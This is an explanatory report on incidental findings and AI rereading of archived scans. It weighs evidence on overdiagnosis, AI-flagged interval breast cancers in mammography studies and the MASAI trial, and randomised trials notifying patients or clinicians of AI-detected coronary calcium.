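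The definition of a finding matters just as much. *Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging* counted only findings that might be serious, and its rate for brain MRI was about a tenth of the 22%. *The impact of reporting magnetic resonance imaging incidental findings* cites a pooled rate of 3.9% for potentially serious findings on brain and body MRI, which rose to 12.8% when findings of uncertain seriousness were included. A hospital planning to reread its archive could therefore see a severalfold change in the number of patients it has to contact just by redefining what counts as a finding.

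### How many turn out to be cancer

O'Sullivan and colleagues also estimated how often an incidental finding in each organ proved to be cancer.

| Organ | Share of incidental findings that were cancer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 42% | 31–54% |
| Ovary | 28% | 11–48% |
| Thyroid | 28% | 20–37% |
| Colon | 17% | 12–21% |
| Prostate | 11% | 1–28% |
| Parotid (a salivary gland) | 5% | 2–10% |
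| Adrenal gland | under 1% | 0–0.5% |
| Brain | about 0% | about 0% |

These figures are shares of the abnormalities found, and a far smaller share of the people scanned have cancer. *Implementation of the NHS England Lung Cancer Screening Programme over 5 years* reports that doctors diagnosed cancers other than lung cancer in 525 of 114,430 people (0.46%). In one of the reviews that O'Sullivan and colleagues included, 917 incidental findings on chest CT needed further investigation and 19 were definitely cancer, or about 48 investigations per cancer.

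The percentages for single organs are uncertain. In 15 of the 20 analyses, the underlying studies disagreed widely, and only the adrenal estimate met the reviewers' standards for both the amount and the consistency of the evidence. Scott and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to differences in how long researchers followed patients and how many lumps they biopsied. A high percentage doesn't necessarily mean danger. The thyroid has one of the highest, but experience in South Korea showed that most small thyroid cancers are harmless. O'Sullivan and colleagues suspect that some of the breast cancers were overdiagnosed too.

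Low percentages are more useful because they can show where follow-up is excessive. A 2009 American guideline recommended that patients with an adrenal lump who did not need surgery have another scan after three to six months and then yearly for one to two years. Fewer than 1% of these lumps are malignant, so this means many scans to find very few cancers. Hormone tests are easier to justify because about 12% of patients with an adrenal lump had a mild excess of cortisol. But the review has no data on how many scans and treatments patients had, or on whether they lived longer as a result.

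### What doctors report about cascades

In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) asked American internists, who are general physicians for adults, what happens after an incidental finding in everyday practice. They analysed answers from 376 doctors, a response rate of 45%. Nearly all had seen an incidental finding lead to a cascade of further care. Most had seen a cascade uncover something important and treatable (91%), and most had seen one that did not (94%). Fruitless cascades were more frequent, with 31% of the doctors seeing one at least once a month, compared with 15% for useful ones.

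Eighty-seven per cent of the doctors said that cascades had harmed their patients. They mentioned psychological harm (68%), the burden of treatment (65%) and cost (58%) most often, and 16% reported physical harm. As reasons for pursuing their most recent incidental finding, 59% said it had seemed clinically important, 44% cited local norms and 31% cited fear of being sued. About half knew of no guideline that covered the finding.

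These are percentages of doctors, not of patients. A doctor who remembers one harmed patient from a long career counts the same as one who sees such a patient every week, so the survey can't be used to estimate a patient's risk from a finding. Doctors may also remember dramatic cases best, which would inflate the figures for both cancers found and harms. The survey also covered blood tests and other tests, and only 54% of the most recent cascades began with a scan. UK Biobank's figures are better for estimating risk because the researchers knew how many people had received a letter. Among letter recipients without serious disease, 12 of 144 (one in 12) had an invasive procedure.

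Estimates of the financial cost vary widely. *Pros and cons of reporting incidental findings in lung cancer screening* (Ledda, Milanese and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which incidental findings accounted for 46% of the reimbursement per patient, an Italian trial that put their cost at $12.67 per participant, and a London pilot that put it at £5.69. The studies measured different things, as the first included treatment while the Italian figure covered only follow-up scans. All three figures are averages, and the bill for a patient who goes on to surgery may be much larger.

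### The argument that follow-up does net harm

Matthew Davenport, a radiologist at the University of Michigan, thinks doctors' habit of pursuing incidental findings does more harm than good. He argues that investigating one amounts to screening a low-risk person with a very sensitive test, so doctors should expect false positives and length bias.

His main example is kidney cancer, which Scott and colleagues also cite. In a study of 15 million older Americans, every 1,000 extra people who had a CT scan of the chest or abdomen were associated with about four extra kidney removals. Of the patients who had this surgery, 4.3% died within 90 days. If the extra scans caused the extra operations, that is roughly one death after surgery for every 5,800 extra people scanned. Between 1975 and 2019, the rate of kidney cancer diagnosis in the United States more than doubled, from 6.8 to 15.9 per 100,000,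 while the death rate barely changed, from 3.6 to 3.4. Surgeons removed 5,624 kidney masses that proved benign in 2009, up from 3,098 in 2000.

Small pancreatic cysts slightly raise the risk of a lethal cancer, but Davenport points out that this cancer grows so fast that a yearly scan is unlikely to catch it while surgery could still help. In one modelling study, monitoring the larger cysts in people over 60 generally added less than six months to life expectancy.

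The kidney evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The study of older Americans compared regions that scan more with regions that scan less, but the regions may also differ in other ways, such as how readily surgeons operate. A death rate can also stay flat while disease rises, if better treatment offsets the rise. Davenport chose his examples to make a case, and he accepts that pursuing a finding can help a patient who has other risk factors for the disease. In RSNA's *Knowing When to Respond to Incidental Findings*, he calls for trials in which one group of patients has no follow-up, but he objects to withholding a finding without asking the patient, because that takes away their right to decide. Until such trials exist, he advises radiologists to follow current guidelines and, where these leave room for judgement, to play down the finding.

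### Findings that nobody follows up

Many incidental findings lead to no further tests or treatment because nobody acts on them. In *Clinical Relevance and Follow-Up of Incidental CT Imaging Findings for COVID-19 Diagnosis*, Marty, Kerber and colleagues (2025) reviewed 683 chest CT scans from 2020 to 2022 at the University Hospital of Zurich. They counted 94 with incidental findings and report that doctors did not pursue the recommended follow-up in 45 of these. The true number is probably lower, because radiologists made recommendations in only 69 cases, and the hospital's records show an outcome, such as a scan, a biopsy or the patient declining, in 45. That would leave about 24 recommendations, roughly a third, that nobody pursued. Most of the 94 findings were trivial, but the researchers judged that ten could cause permanent impairment.

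Some patients also drop out before follow-up. In the London pilot that Ledda and colleagues describe, 159 people agreed to see their GP about a finding and 91 went. Nabile Safdar, a radiologist at Emory University, calls failing to communicate a finding that needed follow-up "one of the most serious failures of our system", especially when the patient comes to harm. Duke University in North Carolina employs staff to make sure such findings reach patients and their doctors. In one year they handled 3,542 examinations, and 11% of the unexpected findings led to a diagnosis of cancer, but the programme also generated more than 2,000 follow-up scans.

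*Significant Incidental Findings in the National Lung Screening Trial* (Gareen, Gutman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study on this side of the argument. It covers 26,445 people from the trial's CT group. The trial, whose overdiagnosis estimates shrank with longer follow-up, recruited from 2002 to 2004. Radiologists reported their findings when the scans were new, and a panel of three doctors later picked out those that might indicate a cancer outside the lung, such as a mass in the kidney. The trial's records showed who was diagnosed with such a cancer within a year of each yearly scan.

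| | Scans with a possible sign of cancer outside the lung | Scans without one |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 2,265 | 72,839 |
| Cancers outside the lung within a year | 67 | 969 |
| Cancers per 1,000 scans | 29.6 | 13.3 |

After adjustment for age, smoking and other differences, a possible sign of cancer was associated with 13.89 more cancers per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 7.03 to 20.75). This figure applies only to the findings that the panel selected. A third of the participants had a significant incidental finding during the trial, but only 7% had one that the panel selected.

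The association is real but modest. About 97% of the scans with a possible sign of cancer were not followed by a cancer diagnosis within the year, and 94% of the cancers were diagnosed after scans with no such sign. In 24 of the 67 cases where a diagnosis did follow a possible sign, the cancer was in a part of the body unrelated to the finding. Gareen and colleagues suggest that an unrelated finding may have brought the patient to a doctor, whose tests then uncovered the cancer. If so, some of the excess diagnoses come from the extra testing, which could turn up harmless cancers as well as dangerous ones.

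The link was clearest for cancers of the urinary system, which include kidney cancer, with 23 per 1,000 scans after a related finding and fewer than 2 per 1,000 otherwise. For breast and digestive cancers, the numbers were too small to rule out chance. Kidney cancer is also Davenport's main example of an overdiagnosed disease. Both he and a doctor who favours following up every kidney mass would expect more diagnoses after a scan shows one, but they disagree about whether those patients live longer. Gareen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that finding these cancers early reduces deaths.

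## Old mammograms: what AI finds in scans once read as normal

When a hospital uses AI to reread old mammograms, it is looking for breast cancer, as the radiologists were when the scans were new. Unlike a kidney mass on a lung scan, a tumour found this way is not an incidental finding. Researchers can also check the AI's results, because screening programmes and cancer registries record which women later developed breast cancer.

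### Cancers that appear between screening rounds

An interval cancer is a breast cancer that causes symptoms, such as a lump, after a normal screening mammogram and before the next one is due. Interval cancers make up around 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, and they tend to be aggressive. The tumour may have grown quickly after the scan, it may have been there but invisible on the mammogram, or the radiologist may have missed it.

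AI can help only if the old scan shows some trace of the cancer. Radiologists study how often it does by rereading scans knowing that cancer followed. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82 of 119 Swiss interval cancers were not visible on the earlier scan, even in hindsight. *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), an American study of 148 cases, found traces more often. Radiologists judged that 17% were reading errors, 26% had faint signs that warranted action and 22% had signs too faint to act on. The AI flagged about nine in ten of the scans with reading errors or actionable signs, but it often marked the wrong spot.

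Hindsight makes a tumour easier to see. *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* warns that "missed" should not imply negligence, which matters if the patient sues. The AI can also be right when radiologists can't confirm its finding. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* covers 120 Norwegian interval cancers whose earlier scans had the highest AI score. The AI had marked the right place on 93 of these scans, but the reviewing radiologists still classed 37 of those 93 as normal. A radiologist who checked such a flag in an archive without knowing that cancer would follow would probably dismiss it.

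### The Massachusetts General Hospital study

Bahl, Langarica and colleagues (2025), in *AI to Reduce the Interval Cancer Rate of Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, reread stored three-dimensional mammograms from 224 women. Radiologists had read each scan as normal, but each woman was then diagnosed with an interval cancer between 2011 and 2023. The rereading was purely for research, since all the women had already been diagnosed.

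The AI, made by Lunit, gave each suspicious spot a score from 0 to 100 and flagged a scan if any spot scored 10 or more. Two radiologists then checked whether the mark was where the cancer later appeared. Marks elsewhere in the breast did not count. The AI had marked the right place in 73 of the 224 cases (32.6%). The cancers it located were larger at surgery than those it missed (37 mm against 22 mm), and more of them had spread to the lymph nodes. The cancers it located had also caused symptoms, so they weren't overdiagnosed.

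At the same threshold, the AI flagged 47 of 333 scans from women who had a normal reading and no cancer over the following year, a false positive rate of 14.1%. It also flagged 89 of 333 scans on which radiologists had raised a false alarm, and it located 282 of 334 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* reports 1,376 cases in the study, but these three groups and the interval cancers add up to 1,224. Lunit funded the work, according to HealthDay's *AI correctly localized almost one third of interval cancers*.

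### Why a whole archive would yield far less

Bahl and colleagues chose the 224 women because they had developed cancer. These women make up 40% of the sample, and the other 333 women had normal scans. Researchers call such a sample enriched, and they use one because 557 scans picked at random would probably have included no more than one interval cancer. Enrichment need not distort sensitivity, which is measured only among women with cancer, or the false positive rate, which is measured only among women without it. But it greatly inflates the share of flags that are correct.

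The American classification study found 148 interval cancers in 184,935 mammograms, or 0.8 per 1,000. In Norway, which screens every two years and so allows more time for cancers to appear, the rate is 1.8 per 1,000. Applying the Massachusetts results to 100,000 mammograms at each rate gives these figures:

| | Enriched sample | 0.8 per 1,000 | 1.8 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 557 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
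| Interval cancers | 224 | 80 | 180 |
| Cancers correctly located | 73 | 26 | 59 |
| False flags on scans without cancer | 47 | about 14,100 | about 14,100 |
| Share of these flags that are right | 61% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

At the American rate, a radiologist would have to check about 540 flags for each cancer the AI had correctly located, compared with about 240 at the Norwegian rate.

A stricter threshold improves these odds, as a study of a real archive shows. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tested a different program on 1,017,208 Norwegian mammograms, taken from 2004 to 2021 from women who were not selected by outcome. The table below leaves out cancers that radiologists already found at screening, since a reread would add nothing for those women.

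| Share of all scans flagged | Flags left to check | Interval cancers among them | Share of flags followed by interval cancer | Share of all interval cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 96,200 | 692 | 0.7% | 38% |
| 3% | about 25,600 | 344 | 1.3% | 19% |
| 1% | about 6,400 | 147 | 2.3% | 8% |

Even if the AI flagged only the most suspicious 1% of mammograms, readers would have to check more than 40 flagged mammograms for each interval cancer, and the AI would miss 92% of the interval cancers. In these figures, a flag counts as correct even if the AI saw the problem in the wrong part of the breast. But it counts as wrong if the cancer was found only at the next screening round, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been early warnings.

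Yet all 344 women in the middle row learned of their cancer within two years of the scan. A hospital that reread the same mammograms five years later would exclude these women and look for cancers that had since caused no symptoms and had not been found on later mammograms. There should be few of these, and many would probably be slow-growing because of length bias. Women who have stopped attending screening may benefit most, because they have had no later mammograms that could reveal a missed cancer.

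Newer software won't necessarily find more of the missed cancers. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, an updated program gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the earlier version. For interval cancers, the figure stayed at about 45%.

### MASAI: AI-supported reading in a randomised trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested AI on new scans rather than an archive, so radiologists could act on an AI flag while the woman was still waiting for her result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned the mammograms of 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists.

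*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes AI-supported reading in which software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots on those scoring 8 or more. One radiologist read each scan that scored 9 or below, and two read each scan that scored 10. The radiologists were told to recall women in the most suspicious 1% unless the flag was an obvious false positive. The counts of interval cancers come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

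| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Invasive | 270 (80%) | 217 (83%) |
| In situ | 68 (20%) | 45 (17%) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

In situ cancers have not yet grown into the surrounding tissue, and some never will. AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with almost no extra false positives and cut the number of readings by 44%.

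The radiologists kept false positives down by rejecting most of the AI's warnings, recalling only 39% of the women whose scans it had put in the top 1%. Without that check, many more women could be recalled. In a study of annual screening described by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), using AI alone would have led to recalls after 14% of two-dimensional mammograms, compared with 7.2% for radiologists.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result. Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported reading would not raise the rate by more than 20%. It did not show that AI-supported reading lowers the rate, because chance could explain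 the difference.

### Earlier diagnosis or overdiagnosis?

AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening. Hernström and colleagues think that most of this gain is useful early diagnosis. Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small and not yet in the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ. Twelve of these were high-grade and so likely to become invasive, and there was no increase in the low-grade kind that is most likely to be harmless. Gommers and colleagues report that the AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, also considers the extra detections a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

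But overdiagnosis would also produce more small tumours that haven't spread. Grade I invasive cancers, which look the least aggressive under the microscope, rose from 67 to 100, accounting for 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers. Hernström and colleagues accept that the nine extra in situ cancers of intermediate grade could add to overdiagnosis.

The interval cancers are consistent with both earlier detection and overdiagnosis. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had 11 fewer. In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, an excess of 65. Without AI, some of those 65 women would have been diagnosed at a later screening, while others might never have known that they had cancer.

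The reported gain in sensitivity doesn't settle the matter either. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

$$\frac{338}{338+82} = 80.5\% \qquad \frac{262}{262+93} = 73.8\%$$

An overdiagnosed cancer adds one to both the numerator and the denominator of sensitivity, which raises sensitivity without helping anyone. In the extreme case where all 65 excess cancers were overdiagnosed, removing them would lower sensitivity to 76.9% (273 of 355) and eliminate more than half of the gain.

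Later screening rounds could separate the two explanations, as longer follow-up did for lung cancer, if both groups are screened the same way from now on. Larger numbers of women will also help. In November 2026 England launched a trial of AI-aided screening due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

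### When the old scan is flagged but the newer one is clear

Suppose AI flags a woman's mammogram from 2021, but radiologists read her 2025 mammogram as normal. A radiologist should first compare the marked spot on both scans. Bahl and colleagues say a radiologist must agree with the AI before anyone is recalled (Allegretto, *AI reduces false-negative rates on screening DBT*). That agreement matters even more when a later scan exists. If the spot has vanished or not grown, the woman can usually continue routine screening. If it has grown, she needs the same tests as anyone with a suspicious mammogram.

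But a clear mammogram can't rule out cancer. Even two radiologists in MASAI found only about three-quarters of the cancers diagnosed by the end of follow-up, so the hospital could run AI on the newer scan as well. Murphy reports in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* that the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network now recommends AI assessment of images as a primary way to identify women at increased risk.

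Trial evidence now supports adding an MRI scan for women whose latest mammogram is clear but scores high for AI-predicted risk. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial of 1,315 such women. The researchers counted a failure of early detection if a woman's cancer was an interval cancer, was invasive and larger than 15 mm, or had reached the lymph nodes. Over 27 months, this happened to 4.8 per 1,000 women who had MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 who did not, so about 47 women were scanned for each failure avoided. The measure leaves out small, harmless cancers, so it can't show how many women MRI overdiagnosed.

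The trial scored current mammograms, so a woman with a high score in 2021 and a low one in 2025 would not have qualified, and its results give no reason to offer her an MRI. Extra mammograms at short intervals "to be safe" would each give her another chance of a false alarm. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* argues that false positives and the follow-up they set off cause more of the day-to-day burden of screening than overdiagnosis does.

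## Coronary calcium: randomised trials of telling patients about old CT scans

Researchers can test whether rereading an archive changes patients' care by telling some patients about a finding on an old scan, leaving others to their usual care and comparing the two groups. None of the studies of old mammograms did this, but two American trials have done it for calcium in the coronary arteries, the vessels that supply the heart muscle. In both trials, AI reread stored chest CT scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. The trials therefore combine archive rereading with opportunistic screening, and the main treatment that could follow is a daily tablet rather than an operation.

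### What the calcium shows

In atherosclerosis, fatty deposits called plaque build up in the walls of the arteries. If a plaque in a coronary artery ruptures, a clot can block the artery and cause a heart attack. Plaques tend to harden with calcium as they age, and calcium appears white on CT. The amount of calcium indicates how much plaque a person has, although *Coronary artery calcium score* points out that it doesn't reflect the softer plaque, which is more dangerous.

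Doctors usually express the amount as an Agatston score. Software marks each spot above a set brightness on each slice of the scan, multiplies its area in square millimetres by a weight from 1 to 4 that depends on its peak brightness, and adds up the results:

$$\text{Agatston score} = \sum_i \text{area}_i \times \text{weight}_i$$

A 10 mm² spot with the highest weight adds 40 points. A score of zero means no visible calcium, and doctors often see a stronger case for medication at 100 or above.

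A dedicated calcium scan is timed to the heartbeat so that the arteries don't blur. An ordinary chest CT isn't, but it covers the heart, and calcium is bright enough to show through some blurring. Across 15 studies, calcium scores from the two kinds of scan had a correlation of 0.96. A Massachusetts General Hospital study, which AuntMinnie reported in July 2026, found that both kinds predicted heart attacks and similar events about equally well. Small amounts of calcium are harder to measure on an ordinary CT because motion can distort them and the contrast dye used for many chest scans can hide them, so a chest CT with no visible calcium doesn't rule out disease.

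Calcium is also common, appearing on 52% of chest CTs in a pooled analysis of 94 studies, yet only 11% of British radiologists in one survey routinely reported it. According to *Top Things to Know* (Wong, 2025), a summary of an American Heart Association statement, Americans have about 19 million ordinary chest CTs a year and only 1 million dedicated calcium scans. If half of the ordinary scans show calcium, that is more than nine million a year.

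In another pooled analysis, people with calcium on a chest CT were 2.6 times as likely as people without it to have a major event such as a heart attack over about four years. Age probably explains some of that gap, since older people have more calcium.

Statins lower LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in plaque. The European Society of Cardiology's *New data presented on the use of coronary artery calcium* (2026) calls them highly effective at preventing heart attacks and strokes caused by atherosclerosis. The evidence is weaker for people whose doctors prescribe a statin because of a calcium finding. Maron (2023), a Stanford researcher who works on the notification trials, cites a registry of 13,644 people followed for a median of 9.4 years. Those with high calcium scores had fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths if they took a statin. But the registry was not a randomised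 trial, and people who keep taking a preventive drug may also look after their health in other ways.

Delay matters less for coronary calcium than for a suspected tumour. Coronary calcium rarely disappears, so a 2016 scan can still help a doctor assess a patient's cardiovascular risk in 2021, and a statin started then may still help.

### NOTIFY-1: from 2,113 patients to 173

NOTIFY-1 was a randomised project in the Stanford Health Care system in California. The researchers looked for patients who had had an ordinary chest CT between 2014 and 2019, had no known disease caused by atherosclerosis and had never been prescribed a statin. An AI program then measured coronary calcium on the stored scans. *Automated coronary calcium scoring using deep learning with multicenter external validation* describes the program's development. On dedicated heart scans, the program took about 3.5 seconds to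 produce a score, while a person took 261 seconds.

| Stage of NOTIFY-1 | Patients remaining |
|---|---|
| Met the first criteria | 2,113 |
| AI found calcium | 424 |
| Still eligible after chart review and further exclusions | 194 |
| Radiologist confirmed the calcium | 173 |

The AI flagged 424 patients. The researchers excluded 230 of them for reasons other than the radiologist's check, then excluded 21 of the remaining 194, about one in nine, because the radiologist did not confirm calcium. The AI was usually right about the calcium, but if Stanford had written to everyone the AI flagged, 251 of the letters would have gone to people the trial excluded.

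The trial randomly assigned 86 patients to notification and 87 to usual care. Each patient in the notification group and their primary care clinician received a message with a picture of the patient's own calcium and the guideline advice on statins.

Within six months, 44 of the 86 notified patients (51.2%) had a statin prescription, compared with 6 of the 87 who were not notified (6.9%). Thirteen notified patients (15.1%) had tests for coronary artery disease, compared with two of the others (2.3%). Most of the extra tests were stress tests, which show how the heart responds to exercise or to a drug that makes it work harder. *Coronary artery calcium score* reports that notified patients also had lower LDL cholesterol and saw their primary care doctors more often. They did not have more cardiology appointments than the others, or more invasive angiograms, in which a doctor threads a tube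 into the coronary arteries.

Unlike UK Biobank, NOTIFY-1 had a comparison group, which shows how many patients would have had tests without being notified. For every 100 people, about 13 more had a heart test and 44 more had a statin prescription in the notified group than in the comparison group.

Some of those tests were probably unnecessary. British radiology and heart-imaging societies advise that calcium in a patient without symptoms is not a reason for more imaging. But telling patients about calcium may prompt some to mention chest pain for the first time, and testing them then makes sense. NOTIFY-1 had only 13 tested patients, too few to show whether the testing helped or harmed them.

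### AI INFORM: telling only the clinician

A larger trial at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, produced a similar rise in treatment without a measured rise in testing. *AI INFORM Trial* (Huck, Blair and colleagues, 2026) describes 660 patients aged 40 to 75 with calcium on an ordinary chest CT less than three years old. The researchers excluded anyone with known coronary disease, earlier heart-artery imaging or a life-limiting condition. The 7% of patients already taking a cholesterol-lowering drug qualified only if their LDL cholesterol was still above 100 mg/dL.

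The clinicians of 325 patients received an alert in the electronic health record and an email. The clinicians of the other 335 received neither, and the trial sent no message to patients in either group.

| | NOTIFY-1 | AI INFORM |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the scans | Taken 2014–2019 | Under three years |
| Who was told | Patient and clinician | Clinician |
| Patients compared | 173 | 660 |
| Follow-up | 6 months | 12 months |
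| Treatment counted | Statin prescribed | Any cholesterol drug started or stepped up |
| Treated: notified / usual care | 51.2% / 6.9% | 62.7% / 19.1% |
| Tests counted | Coronary disease tests | Non-invasive imaging |
| Tested: notified / usual care | 15.1% / 2.3% | 16.6% / 16.9% |

At six months, the treatment rates in AI INFORM were 42.5% and 10.1%. The gap kept growing between six and twelve months, which suggests that some clinicians waited for the patient's next visit before acting on the alert.

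Over the year, LDL cholesterol fell by an average of 17 mg/dL in the notification group and 4 mg/dL in the usual-care group. Ron Blankstein, the trial's senior author, told Hall (2026) in *SCCT* that the fall shows patients were taking the drugs they were prescribed. The alerts had little effect on other preventive treatment. For example, 11.9% of patients in the notification group started aspirin, compared with 10.8% in the usual-care group.

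The researchers presented these interim results from one site as a conference poster in July 2026, while the multicentre trial continued. The trial aims to enrol 1,500 people, according to DecenTrialz's *AI Detection of Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium to Enhance Cardiovascular Disease Prevention*. Nanox.AI, which makes the calcium software, helped to fund the study and would gain if the results encouraged hospitals to buy it. Random assignment limits how far a sponsor's interest can distort a comparison, but the researchers still choose which outcomes to count and emphasise.

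Nine patients died in the notification group and two in the other. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.035), but there are good reasons to suspect chance. The poster compares the groups on 11 outcomes at 12 months besides cholesterol treatment. If those outcomes were independent and the alerts affected none of them, the chance of at least one significant difference would still be about 40%. Only five of the 11 deaths were cardiovascular, four in the notification group and one in the other. It is also hard to see how an alert that led mainly to statin prescriptions could have caused so many deaths within a year.

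Even so, the full trial report should give the cause and timing of every death. The poster's conclusion that cardiovascular outcomes did not differ is also only weakly reassuring, because 660 patients followed for a year have too few heart attacks and strokes to show a modest benefit or harm.

### Why testing rose in only one trial

NOTIFY-1 was small, so its estimate of extra testing is imprecise: the approximate 95% confidence interval is 5 to 21 extra people tested per 100 notified. In AI INFORM, the interval is from about 6 fewer people tested to 5 more. The two intervals barely overlap, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the trials.

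Telling patients may explain why the two trials had different results. A patient who receives a picture of their own heart with white spots on it may ask for a test, and a doctor may order one to reassure them. If only the clinician is alerted, they can explain the finding in person and prescribe a statin at the next visit. But the trials also differed in their hospitals, patients and methods, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of telling patients. To measure that effect, researchers would need to notify every clinician in a trial and randomly assign which patients also receive a message.

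*Prescription of Lipid-Lowering and Antihypertensive Drugs Following Pictorial Information About Subclinical Atherosclerosis* (Sjölander, Carlberg and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of 3,532 people at low to moderate risk who had new ultrasound scans of their neck arteries. When patients and doctors received pictures based on the results, doctors prescribed more cholesterol-lowering drugs but not more blood pressure drugs. The trial supports using pictures to encourage treatment, but it doesn't show whether they also lead to extra heart tests.

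The trials also seem to have counted different tests. Without notification, 2.3% of NOTIFY-1 patients had a coronary test within six months, while 16.9% of AI INFORM patients had non-invasive imaging within a year. The longer follow-up is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. AI INFORM may have counted scans that had little to do with coronary disease, but Huck and colleagues don't define "non-invasive imaging".

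A broad category would make a small rise harder to detect, but it shouldn't hide a rise of 13 per 100, because the extra tests would be added to the routine ones. A category limited to imaging could hide a larger rise, because it would exclude treadmill stress tests that record only the heart's electrical activity, even if notification led to more of them.

The amount of calcium may also affect how much testing follows. In AI INFORM, 64% of patients were in the low-calcium category, and the median score was 46. A clinician told of a small amount has less reason to suspect a blocked artery. A programme that contacts only people with scores above 100 may therefore lead to more testing per message, even if it sends fewer messages.

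A third trial, NOTIFY-PICTURE, also informed both the clinician and the patient, but about new scans. Dudum, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied how notification affected statin prescriptions in *Effects of Real-Time Notification of AI-Detected Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium*. A radiologist confirmed the calcium before patients entered the trial (Stanford Health Care, *Picture of Incidental Calcium To Understand Risk Estimate (PICTURE) Trial*). BiotechHunter, a trial directory, lists 202 participants and says that the messages included images and advice to consider a statin. Because the scans were recent, the trial tested prompt notification and cannot show how patients react to news from an old scan.

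### What the guidelines recommend

In March 2026 the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and nine other associations issued a new guideline on cholesterol and other blood fats (American College of Cardiology, *ACC/AHA Issue Updated Guideline for Managing Lipids, Cholesterol*, 2026). If a scan taken for another reason shows coronary calcium, the guideline recommends that doctors consider it when deciding whether to start or strengthen cholesterol treatment (reproduced in Guideline Central, *Dyslipidemia 2026*, 2026). This applies whether a radiologist or a validated AI program detects the calcium.

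This is a class 1 recommendation, the strongest grade, but the guideline rates the evidence behind it as non-randomised. It applies to findings a doctor already has and doesn't require hospitals to search their archives for more.

The suggested treatment depends on the amount of calcium. For mild incidental calcium, Guideline Central lists a moderate-intensity statin as reasonable to lower LDL cholesterol by 30–49% to below 100 mg/dL. For moderate to severe calcium, it lists a high-intensity statin to lower LDL cholesterol by at least 50% to below 70 mg/dL. Both suggestions are class 2a, a weaker grade than class 1.

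The British guidance starts with a review of the patient's risk factors, such as smoking and blood pressure, and leaves treatment to existing prevention rules. European guidelines, as the European Society of Cardiology summarises them, treat a raised calcium score as a reason to reassess risk in patients at moderate risk or close to a treatment threshold. Hospitals in London and Boston could therefore send different advice about the same archived scan.

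Hospitals can act on calcium in new scans without setting up a notification programme. Fisher, Vandehei and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting the Presence of Coronary Artery Calcium in the Final Impression*, reviewed 5,043 chest CTs and found that appropriate statin use was higher when the radiologist mentioned calcium in the report's closing summary. The study was observational, so radiologists may have been more likely to mention calcium in patients who obviously needed treatment. But adding calcium to the summary costs almost nothing and would leave fewer unreported findings for a later reread.

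### Prescriptions are not heart attacks prevented

Neither NOTIFY-1 nor AI INFORM shows that notification prevents heart attacks. A patient prescribed a statin may never collect it, may stop taking it, or might not have had a heart attack even without it. The closest evidence on clinical events comes from CorCal Outcomes, an American trial that used new, dedicated calcium scans rather than archived ones. It randomly assigned 5,772 people to statin advice based on either their calcium score or a standard risk calculator. After 4.2 years, 2.7% of each group had died or had a heart attack, a stroke or a procedure to reopen an artery.

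CorCal doesn't prove that the two approaches work equally well. Events were rarer than the researchers had expected, and the confidence interval runs from a rate 29% lower in the calcium group to one 38% higher. The calculator led to more than three times as many statin recommendations, but only 23% of the people who received one kept to the treatment, compared with 62% in the calcium group. These differences roughly cancel out, so about the same number of people in each group would have been on statins, which may help explain the similar event rates.

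In CorCal, measuring calcium reduced the number of people doctors advised to take a statin. The Dutch ROBINSCA trial, which also used dedicated scans, had a similar result. *Coronary atherosclerosis screening in asymptomatic adults using coronary artery calcium* reports that doctors had grounds to recommend preventive drugs to 30.7% of men after calcium screening and 43.2% after ordinary risk assessment. For women, the figures were 16.8% and 26.7%.

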